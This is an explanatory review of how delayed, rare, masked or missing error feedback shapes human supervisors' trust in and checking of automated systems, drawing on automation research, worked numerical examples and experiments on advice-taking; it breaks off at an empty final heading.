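# How delayed error feedback affects human supervision of automated systems

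## How supervisors learn from errors and what delay changes

A supervisor here is anyone who watches, checks or approves what an automated system does and can step in, such as a pilot watching an autopilot or a loan manager signing off a scoring program's recommendations. Supervisors learn how far to trust a system mainly by seeing it make errors, but they don't always see those errors promptly. Feedback delay is the time between a system's error and the moment the supervisor can learn of it. The delay can last a few seconds or several years, and there are some errors the supervisor can never learn of.

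Engineers call this work supervisory control. A computer runs the process from moment to moment, while a person sets its goals, receives its reports and occasionally adjusts it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act has since required people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't settle what good oversight consists of. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when the risk requires it. It separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-generated report, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks and has the system retrained if it drifts. Delay affects the two differently. The radiologist must judge the report before anyone knows how the patient fares, and needs to learn the outcome later to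 judge the next report better. The person studying aggregate results uses the outcomes as data, and late outcomes are missing from that data.

### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is the supervisor's belief that the system will do its job under uncertainty, and reliance is the act of accepting the system's output or leaving it in control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust between people and applies it to machines. It classes trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour because trust alone does not determine reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes too much time or effort.

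Calibration is the match between the supervisor's trust and the system's real performance. Overreliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output more often than its real error rate justifies. Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in the system's capability over time. If supervisors learn of errors two months after they happen, their trust cannot follow those changes closely, however attentive they are.

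Lee and See list three grounds for trust: performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Late feedback weakens the evidence on performance. A supervisor who understands the algorithm can still reason about where it is likely to fail, and one who knows the designers' intentions can notice when colleagues use the system for something else. But if the system is opaque, the supervisor has little to go on besides its track record.

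Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its risk warrants. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some normative rate, and performance fails as a result. They note that the last element is somewhat circular, since it defines the behaviour partly by the failure it is supposed to explain, and that some researchers prefer only to compare the monitoring rate with an optimal one. The experiments point to divided attention rather than smugness. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that moving attention to the manual tasks may be rational when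 the automation is highly reliable.

Automation bias is favouring an automated system's output over contradicting evidence, so it can occur only when such evidence is available. A supervisor who accepts a wrong output before any such evidence is available may be overrelying on the system, but not because of automation bias.

### The practice that monitoring depends on

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified two tasks that remain for people once a process plant is automated: monitoring whether the automatic system is operating correctly, and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it is not. Both tasks require knowledge that people acquire by running the process themselves, and automation removes that practice.

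Supervisors lose manual skill first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output oscillate around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that a skilled operator who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again. After taking over, such an operator has to act, wait for the response, and, if the response is bad, work out whether the plant is faulty or the action was misjudged. Working out which earlier action or component caused a later result is called credit assignment, and it is hard even when the response takes only a minute.

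Operators' understanding of the process decays too. This knowledge, she wrote, "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", and people remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Vigilance studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, because designers install computers to decide faster than people and take more into account. The operator can only judge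 whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, and that depends on the results and how soon they arrive.

Bainbridge based her argument on studies of manual control, memory and vigilance. She did not compare supervisors who had quick feedback with those who had slow feedback, so her paper gives a reason to expect harm from delay but does not measure it.

### When experience teaches

Long experience makes some professionals very good judges, but it can also make people confident without improving their judgement. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied the skill of fire commanders and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for developing skilled judgement. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The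 person must also have an adequate chance to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler similarly argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback, which experience can provide only if the task is predictable.

Fire commanders and neonatal nurses meet both conditions reasonably well. People who pick individual shares do not, because their environment gives them almost no valid cues, and faster feedback would not help them. Delay is therefore only one of the reasons learning can fail.

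Feedback can also be good for one part of a job and poor for another. Kahneman and Klein observe that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They think this experience makes overconfidence more likely, and they found that how certain a person feels is not a reliable guide to whether a judgement is sound. Similarly, a supervisor of a single machine can have plenty of practice with errors that show up quickly but little with those that show up late.

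People may not learn from feedback even when they receive it. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Group statistics from the training school later showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but he remained just as confident that he understood each new candidate he met.

Kahneman and Klein were writing chiefly about people who judge patients, fires or investments, whereas a supervisor of automation judges a system's output. The conditions should also apply to supervisors, since people learn from cues and results to judge whether an output is likely to be wrong, but most of their evidence does not test this. They held that algorithms which replace human judgement must remain under human supervision, and warned that this supervision is hard to maintain because operators become more passive once an algorithm makes the decisions.

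Prompt feedback can mislead as badly as late feedback. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions always came true because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. Hogarth had earlier called such settings "wicked" because their feedback is poor, misleading or missing, unlike "kind" settings, where it is accurate and plentiful.

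The 2015 paper makes the distinction more exact by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. In a wicked environment, a larger sample may not help, because the added cases also come from the wrong population. People tend to assume that the settings match. Hogarth and colleagues do not attribute this to laziness alone, since even someone who knows that cases are missing often has no clear way to correct for them.

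### Five ways for an error to stay out of sight

The term "hidden errors" covers at least five situations, which people often treat as alike. A remedy for one can be useless for another.

Late errors happen at an ordinary rate but come to light only after a delay. A program that approves invoices may pay a fraudulent one today, and the real supplier may not complain until two months later. Supervisors will learn of such errors if they wait, but harm may occur in the meantime.

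When errors are rare, supervisors have few cases to learn from, even if feedback is instant. If a system makes 200 decisions a day and errs once in 100,000, the supervisor will wait 500 days on average to see an error. Bainbridge thought simulators could supply some of the missing cases. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

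A masked fault is one whose effects the automation compensates for or misreports, so the displays look normal. For example, if a tank has a slow leak, a controller can hold the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. The level gauge reads correctly throughout, and the operator learns of the leak when the valve can open no further. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against the change, so no trend is apparent until it is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously and should monitor unusual movements in the variables. Unlike a late error, a masked fault has often left traces that a different display could show immediately, such as the valve's position.

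Dormant faults in standby or safety devices show only when someone tests the device or the plant needs it. When nothing is wrong, a failed alarm and a working one are both silent. Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system is not working properly. The supervisor can't learn from months of silence whether the alarm works, so the interval between tests largely determines how long a fault can go unnoticed.

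Waiting longer or testing equipment cannot recover an outcome that the decision itself prevented. A refused loan can neither default nor be repaid, so a lender never learns which refusals were mistakes. Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager who selects by test score and sees how the high scorers perform, but has no performance data on the low scorers because the firm never hired them. Because wrong approvals eventually lead to visible losses and wrong refusals do not, a supervisor who learns only from the losses will tend to think a strict system is a good one.

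Real failures mix these. A masked fault can sit behind a dormant one, and an error can be both rare and late.

### A system that looks five times better than it is

Late errors are the easiest of the five to put into numbers. Suppose a system makes 200 decisions a day and gets 5% of them wrong, or 10 a day. Two of these errors show up immediately, perhaps because a customer calls, and the other eight surface 60 days later.

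For the first 60 days, the supervisor sees two errors in every 200 decisions, an error rate of 1%. By the end of day 60, the record holds 12,000 decisions and 120 known errors. The usual 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in a sample of that size, runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. This narrow interval is misleading because the calculation treats every decision without a reported error as correct, when 480 of them are errors that have yet to surface. Collecting more decisions of the same age would narrow the interval around the same wrong figure.

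The error rate a supervisor sees is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors that have surfaced so far. Here that is 5% × 0.2, or 1%.

Supervisors can correct for the delay by counting only decisions old enough for their errors to be known. On day 90, these are the 6,000 decisions from the first 30 days, which had 300 errors, or 5%. Dividing all known errors by all decisions gives 2.3%, because some errors among the 12,000 newest decisions have not yet been found.

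| End of day | All decisions | Known errors | Known errors ÷ all decisions | Decisions old enough to count | Errors among them | Rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12,000 | 120 | 1.0% | 0 | – | – |
| 65 | 13,000 | 170 | 1.3% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 90 | 18,000 | 420 | 2.3% | 6,000 | 300 | 5% |
| 180 | 36,000 | 1,320 | 3.7% | 24,000 | 1,200 | 5% |

The running total approaches the true error rate slowly because after day 60 there are always 480 errors still to come. The count of older decisions is accurate almost as soon as it is available. By day 65 it covers only 1,000 decisions, but its confidence interval, roughly 3.6% to 6.4%, already excludes anything near 1%.

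A supervisor who needs an estimate sooner could divide the visible error rate by the share of errors that normally surface on the first day. If that share is 20%, a visible rate of 1% on the first day gives an estimated rate of 5%. The supervisor can only learn the share from earlier decisions that someone has followed to the end, and a new system has none. Neither method recovers missing outcomes. If a loan is refused, for example, nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid it, even after 60 days.

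### How a careful supervisor comes to stop checking

Checking costs time, and a sensible supervisor checks where it pays. It pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check.

Suppose each check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $100. The threshold error rate is then 2 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 2.5%. The supervisor should check every decision if the error rate is above this threshold and, by this calculation alone, check none if it is below.

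The system's true error rate is 5%, so a $2 check saves $4 on average. Checking all 200 decisions each day would cost $400 and prevent $800 of losses. At the apparent rate of 1%, the same check seems to save only 80 cents, a net loss of $1.20. Suppose the supervisor has been spot-checking five decisions a week. Over 60 days, about 43 checks will probably turn up one or two errors, too few to cast doubt on a rate based on 12,000 decisions. The supervisor concludes that checking loses money and stops. By the end of day 60, the organisation has missed out on a net saving of about $24,000 compared with checking every decision.

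This is overreliance, because the real error rate does not justify accepting the output. It is also complacency, if complacency is judged by the actual risk. Yet the supervisor paid attention, ignored no contrary evidence, and applied the right rule to the only figure available. An investigator who reads the file a year later, when it includes all the errors, could easily mistake the decision for negligence.

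It still had flaws. Someone who knew that errors could take 60 days to surface had reason to distrust a 60-day record. The threshold calculation also omits part of a check's value. Besides preventing losses, a check gives feedback on the day of the decision, even on errors that would otherwise take two months to appear. Five random checks a day, at $10, would have caught about 12 errors in 300 decisions by day 60. That is 4% of decisions, and because checks miss a fifth of errors, the true error rate would be about 5%. Without checks, the supervisor learns only about errors that surface without a check, and the overly favorable figure was based on those errors alone.

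A belief of this kind can prevent its own correction. Hogarth and colleagues describe a related pattern, the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once went badly for them and so never find out whether the bad impression was fair. In the example, a good impression goes uncorrected because the supervisor has stopped looking for errors. The late errors do eventually arrive, and a supervisor who relies on the running total will see it reach the 2.5% threshold on day 96, a month after the count of older decisions could have settled the question.

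### Errors from a version no longer in use

The count of older decisions has its own weakness, which is that it describes the past. On day 90 it covers days 1 to 30. If the supplier replaced the software on day 45, the 5% figure is accurate only for the old system. If the supplier issued a new version every six weeks, each version would be replaced before any of its late errors surfaced, and the supervisor would never have a full record of the system in use. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, the setting in which the supervisor learned no longer matches the setting in which the lesson applies. Their example is a manager who does not realise that the pool of job applicants has changed.

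Late feedback can therefore produce too little trust as well as too much. Suppose a better version arrives on day 61, with a true error rate of 1% and the same split between quick and late errors. It makes two errors a day, of which 0.4 on average show at once. Meanwhile, eight of the old version's late errors are reported each day until day 120. A supervisor who divides each day's reported errors by that day's decisions will calculate an error rate of 4.2% for two months, and will start checking a system that no longer needs it.

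Supervisors can prevent this mistake by sorting errors by the date and version of the decision that caused them, rather than by the date of the complaint. This requires a record that links each complaint to its decision. Even then, the system makes about 12,000 other decisions between a late error and its discovery, and staff may also have changed settings, inputs or procedures. The supervisor may therefore know which decision failed without knowing what caused the failure.

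## Experiments on controlling systems that respond late

In much of the laboratory work on late feedback, people control a process themselves. Volunteers run a simulated forest, cold store or company, known as a microworld, in which the results of each decision take time to appear. These experiments can show how well people learn when results come late, and whether practice or better information helps. They cannot measure trust in automation or reliance on it, because the volunteers have no automated system to watch.

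### Three kinds of delay

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delay with NEWFIRE, a simulation in which the participant plays a fire chief. *Achieving what cannot be done* (Brehmer and Nählinder, 2004) describes a map of 324 forest squares, one of which turns red when a fire starts. The fire then spreads with the wind. The chief has eight fire-fighting units and sends one to a square by clicking on the unit and then on the square. The unit crosses one square each time the screen updates, every 10 or 20 seconds, and on arrival it needs more time to set up and put the fire out.

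Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making* (2005), distinguish three delays in such a task:

- Dead time is the interval between a decision and the moment the system starts to respond, such as the minutes before a crew leaves the station.
- A time constant is the time a decision needs to take effect, for example while the crew drives to the fire and fights it.
- An information delay is the interval between the effect and the moment the decision maker learns of it. The fire may be out, but the crew's report has not arrived.

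The chief experiences all three delays as the same wait between order and result, and needs extra information to tell them apart. But they call for different responses. If the drive is long, the chief should send enough units for the size the fire will be when they arrive. If the reports are late, the chief should hesitate before sending more units, because the fire may already be out. Delayed feedback in supervision is most like the late reports, because the automated system has already made its error by the time the supervisor learns of it.

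### What the fire chiefs learned

In Brehmer's earlier experiments, participants soon coped with time constants by sending many units at once, but they had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest this is because people can watch a unit cross the map but have to infer the other two delays.

The next experiment tested whether people had succeeded with time constants because they understood them. Ten students fought 28 fires each. A fire near the base needed one unit, while a distant fire needed four because it would have spread by the time help arrived. On average, the students sent 3.2 units to each near fire and 4.2 to each distant one. They lost an average of 5.7 squares to each distant fire, although correct orders from the starting positions would have held the loss to four. Their results improved after the first seven fires and then levelled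 off.

The students had also found a way to avoid estimating the delay. Before each fire broke out, they moved nearly all their units, apparently so that one would be close to any fire. In a second experiment, with 40 students, those who could not move units in advance no longer sent different numbers to fires that needed one unit and fires that needed four.

Practice with correction did not help much either. Brehmer and Elg gave 46 students 60 fires, each of which needed either one unit or two. As soon as a student gave the orders, the program displayed the word "good" or made the student watch the correct solution. Performance did not change significantly from the first ten fires to the last ten. The students could have learned almost at once or not at all, and Brehmer and Elg conclude that they did not learn the time constants. The students tended to send more units than the fire required,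 a rule Brehmer and Elg call "better safe than sorry".

These students received feedback within seconds, although the fire and the units were slow to respond. The experiment therefore shows that people find a slow process hard to anticipate even with prompt correction, but it does not measure the harm done by late feedback. It also suggests that making a delay visible is not enough to teach people to allow for it. Sending more units than necessary can work when units are plentiful. Similarly, a supervisor can check every output, which requires no estimate of the error rate but wastes effort if errors are rare.

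### Acting again before the first action has worked

The best-known example of misjudged delay is the beer distribution game, which John Sterman used in experiments he published in 1989. Hsiao's *Exploration of Outcome Feedback for Dynamic Decision Making* describes the rules. Four players run a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer, and each orders beer from the next business up the chain. They pay for beer in stock and for orders they cannot fill, and they are not allowed to talk to each other.

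Suppose the retailer is 20 cases short of its target stock, and deliveries take four weeks. The stock stays 20 cases short until the first delivery, so each week for four weeks the retailer orders 20 cases beyond what it needs to replace normal sales. The first delivery fills the gap, but 60 unneeded cases are still on their way. The retailer then cuts its orders, so the wholesaler sees demand surge and then collapse.

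The retailer could avoid this by subtracting the extra cases already on order from its next order. Bakken (1989), in *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games; Using Performance as a Measure*, reports Sterman's finding that players do better when they pay due attention to this supply line. According to Hsiao, people in Sterman's experiments performed badly even though they had complete information, in figures and graphs, on their results and on every variable in the task.

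*Dynamic decision-making of airline pilots in low-fidelity simulation* (2020) reports on 478 working pilots who used COLDSTORE, a simulation of a supermarket cold room with a broken thermostat. They had eight minutes to bring the temperature to 4°C with a regulator that runs from 0 to 200. The settings do not correspond to degrees, and the temperature responds late and out of proportion to changes in the setting. The pilots had to work out this relationship without an explanation. Four coders, two of them pilots, sorted the records by approach, and at least three had to agree on each classification. A pilot succeeded if the temperature stayed within 10% of the target at the end.

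| Approach | What the pilot did | Pilots | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptor | Waited to see the response, then adjusted gradually | 143 (29.9%) | 116 (81%) |
| Cautious | Made small adjustments continually | 169 (35.4%) | 19 (11%) |
| Changer | Began with large adjustments, then switched approach | 52 (10.9%) | 7 (13%) |
| Oscillator | Moved the regulator between its extremes throughout | 17 (3.6%) | 0 |
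| Unclassified | Fitted none of these patterns | 97 (20.3%) | 44 (45%) |

In all, 61% of the pilots failed. The Cautious group made small, frequent corrections, which look like good practice but kept these pilots from noticing the delay. A pilot who adjusts the regulator again before the temperature has responded cannot tell which adjustment caused the change that follows.

The 81% success rate overstates the benefit of waiting because the coders' description of an Adaptor included reaching the target and staying there. The experiment also had no version without a delay, so it cannot separate the effect of the delay from that of the odd regulator scale. The paper concludes that pilots did better than the general population, about 20% of whom had adapted in earlier research. That comparison is between separate studies and depends on how each one treated people who fitted no pattern.

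Pilots who used the less successful approaches rated their own performance lower, but they could see a thermometer for the whole eight minutes. A supervisor who cannot see the system failing has no such reading and can do badly without suspecting it.

### The pull of quick returns

Delay can lead people to overcorrect when steering towards a known target, and it can also affect which target they choose. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) ran two experiments with a simulated service firm to study, among other questions, how delay and uncertain outcomes together affect the choice of strategy.

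A short conference paper, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, gives the design and figures of what appears to be an early version of the first experiment. Each participant set the level of pay and the structure of the work. Two combinations were profitable: a "low road" of low pay and simple, standardised work, and a "high road" of high pay and more complex work. The high road was 50% more profitable in the long run, but it required spending on staff and skills before it brought any benefit.

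The researchers randomly assigned participants to short or long delays, and to results with or without random noise. Participants played four rounds of 24 simulated quarters, saw the profits as they went, and then named the strategy they thought best for the long term. The researchers rewarded them for finding the best one. Of 859 recruits, a third passed a strict test of attention and understanding, and 249 of those completed the experiment attentively.

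Long delays moved the final choices towards the low road on both pay and work structure, and significantly reduced the profits of the strategies people chose. Noise lowered profits too, but only when delays were short. Confusion about the instructions is an unlikely explanation, since these participants had shown that they understood the task. Still, delay, noise and participants' backgrounds together accounted for only 3% to 7% of the variation in the outcomes, so delay was a poor predictor of what any one person would choose.

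A participant who takes the high road by raising pay sees costs go up at once, while the gains from more capable staff come quarters later. If the participant gives up before then, the record shows the strategy's costs but none of its benefits, and the participant draws a false conclusion from accurate figures. Cutting pay has the opposite effect, with the savings appearing first.

More experience does not easily correct this, because delay multiplies the possibilities a learner has to consider. A firm that chooses among three pay levels every quarter has three cases to compare if profit depends only on the current choice, but 243 (3⁵) if profit depends on the last five choices. Rahmandad, in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (2008), simulated learners on a computer and found that the complexity of learning grew exponentially with the delay and that the learners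 abandoned good long-term strategies early.

Rahmandad and Gary found that longer delays drew both experienced managers and general participants towards strategies with rapid returns. Delay and uncertainty also led people to keep the strategies they had favoured from the start. Managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, and so did worse than general participants when the simulated firm did not work as they expected. A manager who wrongly believes that higher wages never pay for themselves would soon see contrary evidence if results came quickly, but when results are slow, the first few quarters seem to confirm the belief.

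The pilots' results weakly suggest the opposite. Adaptors had more years in aviation on average than Oscillators, although there were only 17 Oscillators and no other pair of groups differed significantly on this measure. The two findings are compatible, because experience with slow-responding systems can help someone notice a delay, while a firm belief about what works can stop them from waiting for the evidence.

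Checking an automated system resembles the high road because it takes effort immediately, while much of its benefit comes later. However, Rahmandad and Gary asked participants to choose pay and working practices, not inspection regimes.

### When a few seconds matter

In the firm and the cold room, other decisions come between an action and its result, so it is hard to tell which decision caused the result. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil showed in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2003) that delay can interfere with learning even when nothing comes in between and the person knows exactly which response the feedback refers to.

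Participants sorted simple images into categories and learned after each response whether it was right. In one version, the categories followed a rule that people could put into words, such as grouping images with narrow stripes together, whatever the angle of the stripes. In the other version, the width at which an image changed category depended on the angle of its stripes, so participants had to combine the two features in a way that is hard to describe. Some participants got feedback immediately, and others waited up to ten seconds.

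Delaying the feedback reduced accuracy when people had to combine features to categorize items, but not when a verbal rule was enough. When they had to combine features, the delay also led more people to use simple rules that did not fit the categories. The usual explanation is that people can keep a rule in mind until the feedback comes, whereas learning to combine features is more automatic and needs feedback before the brain activity behind the response fades.

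Both kinds of learning matter to supervisors. A clerk who checks every invoice from a new supplier is following a rule. A radiologist who feels that an AI system's output looks wrong but can't say why is probably relying on something closer to the second kind. Kahneman and Klein's claim that intuitive skill requires rapid feedback fits this result, and it suggests delay would damage the radiologist's sense of what looks wrong before it damaged the clerk's rule.

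The experiment does not show that rules survive long delays. After ten seconds, participants can still remember both the image and the reason for their response, but after two months the clerk will have forgotten most invoices. Credit assignment is even harder if several AI advisers contributed to a decision, because the clerk must also work out which of them was wrong.

### Explaining the system instead of reporting its results

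If people learn so little from late results, one remedy is to tell them how the system works. Researchers compare three kinds of help with these tasks, which Hsiao defines. Outcome feedback reports the results of earlier decisions. Cognitive feedback describes the task, including how its variables affect one another. Feedforward, in this literature, means simple rules for making good decisions.

Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993), in *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, compared cognitive feedback, feedforward and outcome feedback among people managing simulated software projects. The cognitive feedback group performed best, followed by the feedforward group, and the outcome feedback group did poorly. Goodwin (1991) made the same comparison in a thesis, *Feedback in dynamic decision making*, and also found that cognitive feedback produced the best performance.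 Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid supervised the thesis, so it adds little independent support.

A late software project shows why an explanation might help. The manager learns from outcome feedback that the project is behind schedule, and may respond by hiring, see no improvement, and hire again, much as the beer retailer keeps ordering. An explanation that new staff need training, and that experienced staff have to stop work to train them, gives the manager a reason to wait. The manager can also use it to estimate roughly when the project should improve, and therefore when a lack of improvement would mean that hiring had failed.

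Outcome feedback in these tasks also does not show players what the best decision would have been, a weakness Hsiao identifies by comparing the tasks with weather forecasting. A forecaster who predicts rain on a dry day learns from the outcome what the forecast should have been, but a beer retailer who learns the month's costs does not learn which orders would have been best or what they would have cost. Hsiao therefore designed an experiment in which some players would also see a strong competitor's decisions and results, as a standard for judging their own.

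The 1993 experiment compared kinds of information, not lengths of delay, so it does not establish that an explanation makes up for late results. *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* reports two studies in which some kinds of support made performance worse. In a real-time task, watching the system and choosing what to do compete for attention, and an extra display or instruction may take up some of it. An explanation that a supervisor can study beforehand would avoid part of this problem.

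Cognitive feedback would also have to be correct. The designers of a microworld know how it works because they wrote its equations. A supplier can describe how an automated system is meant to behave, but the description will leave out any unknown faults. Cognitive feedback can still prepare supervisors for normal delays in a working system and help them recognise behaviour that does not fit the description.

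### Steering and supervising are different jobs

The fire chiefs, pilots and players all controlled the process themselves, so the delayed results were consequences of their own decisions. A supervisor of automation usually judges a machine's decisions, which is easier to learn from in one respect. If an invoice that the system approved proves fraudulent, the supervisor knows it should have been rejected, just as the forecaster knows after a dry day what the right forecast was.

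The typical mistakes also differ. People who steer a slow system tend to do too much, such as by ordering beer again or repeatedly adjusting the regulator. A supervisor who sees no errors has no reason to act, and is more likely to do too little. But supervisors sometimes have to steer a slow system too. When the automation fails and they take over the controls, they face the same problem as the pilots in COLDSTORE, possibly after years without practice. The problem also arises when someone adjusts the automated system itself, for instance by changing its alarm threshold, and has to wait for the effect before adjusting it again.

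Most of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and two hours, and many of the participants were students with nothing at stake beyond a small payment. Participants knew that they were in charge and that their decisions were being tested. None had to decide whether to believe another party's answer. That is a supervisor's main task, and studying it requires experiments of a different design.

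## Experiments on trusting an automated adviser whose errors are not shown

An automated adviser recommends an answer and leaves the decision to a person. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied what people use to decide how far to rely on such advice when they never learn which recommendations were right. They had in mind cases such as college admissions, where it takes a long time to find out how good a model's predictions were and nobody ever knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

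The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each task they read 22 facts about a real speed date, such as the two people's ages and how attractive one found the other, and predicted whether that person wanted to meet the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. The researchers knew from the speed-dating event what the person had decided, but they never told participants which predictions were right.

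### Agreement in place of accuracy

The first experiment had 301 participants, who each judged 30 dates. For the first 20, Lu and Yin picked dates on which people in a pilot study had felt sure and at least 80% had given the same answer. The majority was right on 14 of these dates and wrong on six. Lu and Yin then wrote the predictions of three models by hand. Each model was right on 14 dates, but the models differed in how often they agreed with the majority.

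| Model | Agreed with the majority | Both right | Both wrong | Only the model right | Only the majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 20 of 20 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium agreement | 14 of 20 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Low agreement | 8 of 20 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Each participant worked with one of the three models. People in the pilot study had felt unsure about the last ten dates, and all three models gave identical predictions for these, again with 70% accuracy. Any difference between the groups in how much they relied on the model for these ten dates therefore came from what they had experienced in the first 20.

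Participants relied more on a model that had agreed with them more often. When the model contradicted their first answer, the high-agreement group switched to its answer more often than the low-agreement group, by about half a standard deviation. The high-agreement group followed the model more even on the dates it got wrong. They also rated it as more accurate, competent, reliable and understandable, although it was exactly as accurate as the other two models.

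The low-agreement model could have helped participants the most, because it was right about all six dates that the majority got wrong. The high-agreement model also got all six wrong. Participants would still have needed some way to tell when to follow the low-agreement model, since it was wrong about six other dates that the majority got right.

### When agreement is a fair guide

Agreement has one great advantage for a supervisor, which is that it is available immediately, however late the outcomes are. It can also be informative. Suppose a person and an adviser answer yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

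agreement = (person's accuracy × adviser's accuracy) + (person's error rate × adviser's error rate).

If the person is right 95% of the time and the adviser 70%, they agree on 68% of questions. A person who assumes their own answers are always right will estimate the adviser's accuracy at 68%, which is nearly correct. But if the person is right 70% of the time and the adviser 95%, they also agree on 68% of questions, and the same assumption leads the person to underestimate the adviser's accuracy by 27 percentage points.

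Shared errors distort the estimate in the other direction. An adviser that copies a person who is right 70% of the time will always agree with that person but be wrong on 30% of questions. A model trained on a department's past decisions may come close to this, because it can learn the department's mistakes along with its good judgements.

Lu and Yin took the idea from research on advice between people. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, compared an adviser who shared the participant's bias, one with no bias and one with the opposite bias. Participants who received feedback after every trial trusted the adviser who shared their bias least and the one with the opposite bias most. Without feedback, the pattern of trust was significantly different. Each group had only about two dozen people, but the result suggests that people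 need feedback to detect a shared bias.

In a third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback, Lu and Yin varied how sure people felt about the dates on which they agreed or disagreed with the model. Participants who mostly agreed with the model on dates they felt sure about relied on it less if they disagreed with it on other such dates. For participants who mostly agreed with it on dates they felt unsure about, disagreeing on dates they felt sure about made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin infer that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know. This evidence is weaker because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, and the researchers had to exclude about a quarter of participants to make the groups comparable.

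Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found a much smaller effect of agreement. They asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. On the ten hard cases among the first 15, the program switched between two equally accurate models so that the prediction it showed matched the participant's own in nine, five or one of them. Among participants who received no outcome feedback, those with five matches later relied on the model somewhat more than those with one, though this difference was clear only on hard cases. Nine matches did not increase reliance. Agreement did make participants without feedback more confident in their own predictions.

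These results may be consistent with Lu and Yin's. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where participants were right only 45% of the time, so the model's agreement with them was weak evidence of its accuracy. Participants also saw the model's estimated probability of rearrest, so they had more than agreement to go by. Agreement probably matters most to people who are confident in their own answers, and it misleads them most when that confidence is misplaced.

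### What one accuracy figure changes

Lu and Yin's second experiment tested whether the effect of agreement persists once people know how a model has performed. The 466 participants judged the same dates as before. This time there were four models, which agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 dates and were right about either 50% or 80% of them. After the 20th date, participants saw how accurate their model had been so far.

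Participants then relied more on the accurate models, and agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. Among participants whose model had been 80% accurate, those it had agreed with more often relied on it slightly less, but the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that people may start to doubt their own judgement when they learn that a model that disagreed with them half the time was usually right.

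This experiment is the closest of the three to delayed feedback, because participants received the information as a total after 20 decisions. It suggests that a late report can override an impression people formed without it. However, the wait was short, the figure was accurate, and participants had no reason to suspect that it left out some errors. If the figure omitted errors that surface late, a supervisor who trusted it over their own doubts would lose a useful warning. Lu and Yin raise a similar concern, that people who go by observed performance alone will overlook what they could learn from their disagreements with a model.

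A short record is also imprecise. If a model gets 16 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Participants also learned the model's accuracy on dates people felt sure about, and used that figure to judge its advice on dates they felt unsure about.

People can also rely on their expectations about AI when they have no record of an adviser's performance. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. Those who relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing its quality did worse than they would have done alone, and their performance recovered once they learned how effective the adviser was. Their expectations of what AI could do contributed to this overreliance.

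### Correcting the wrong decision

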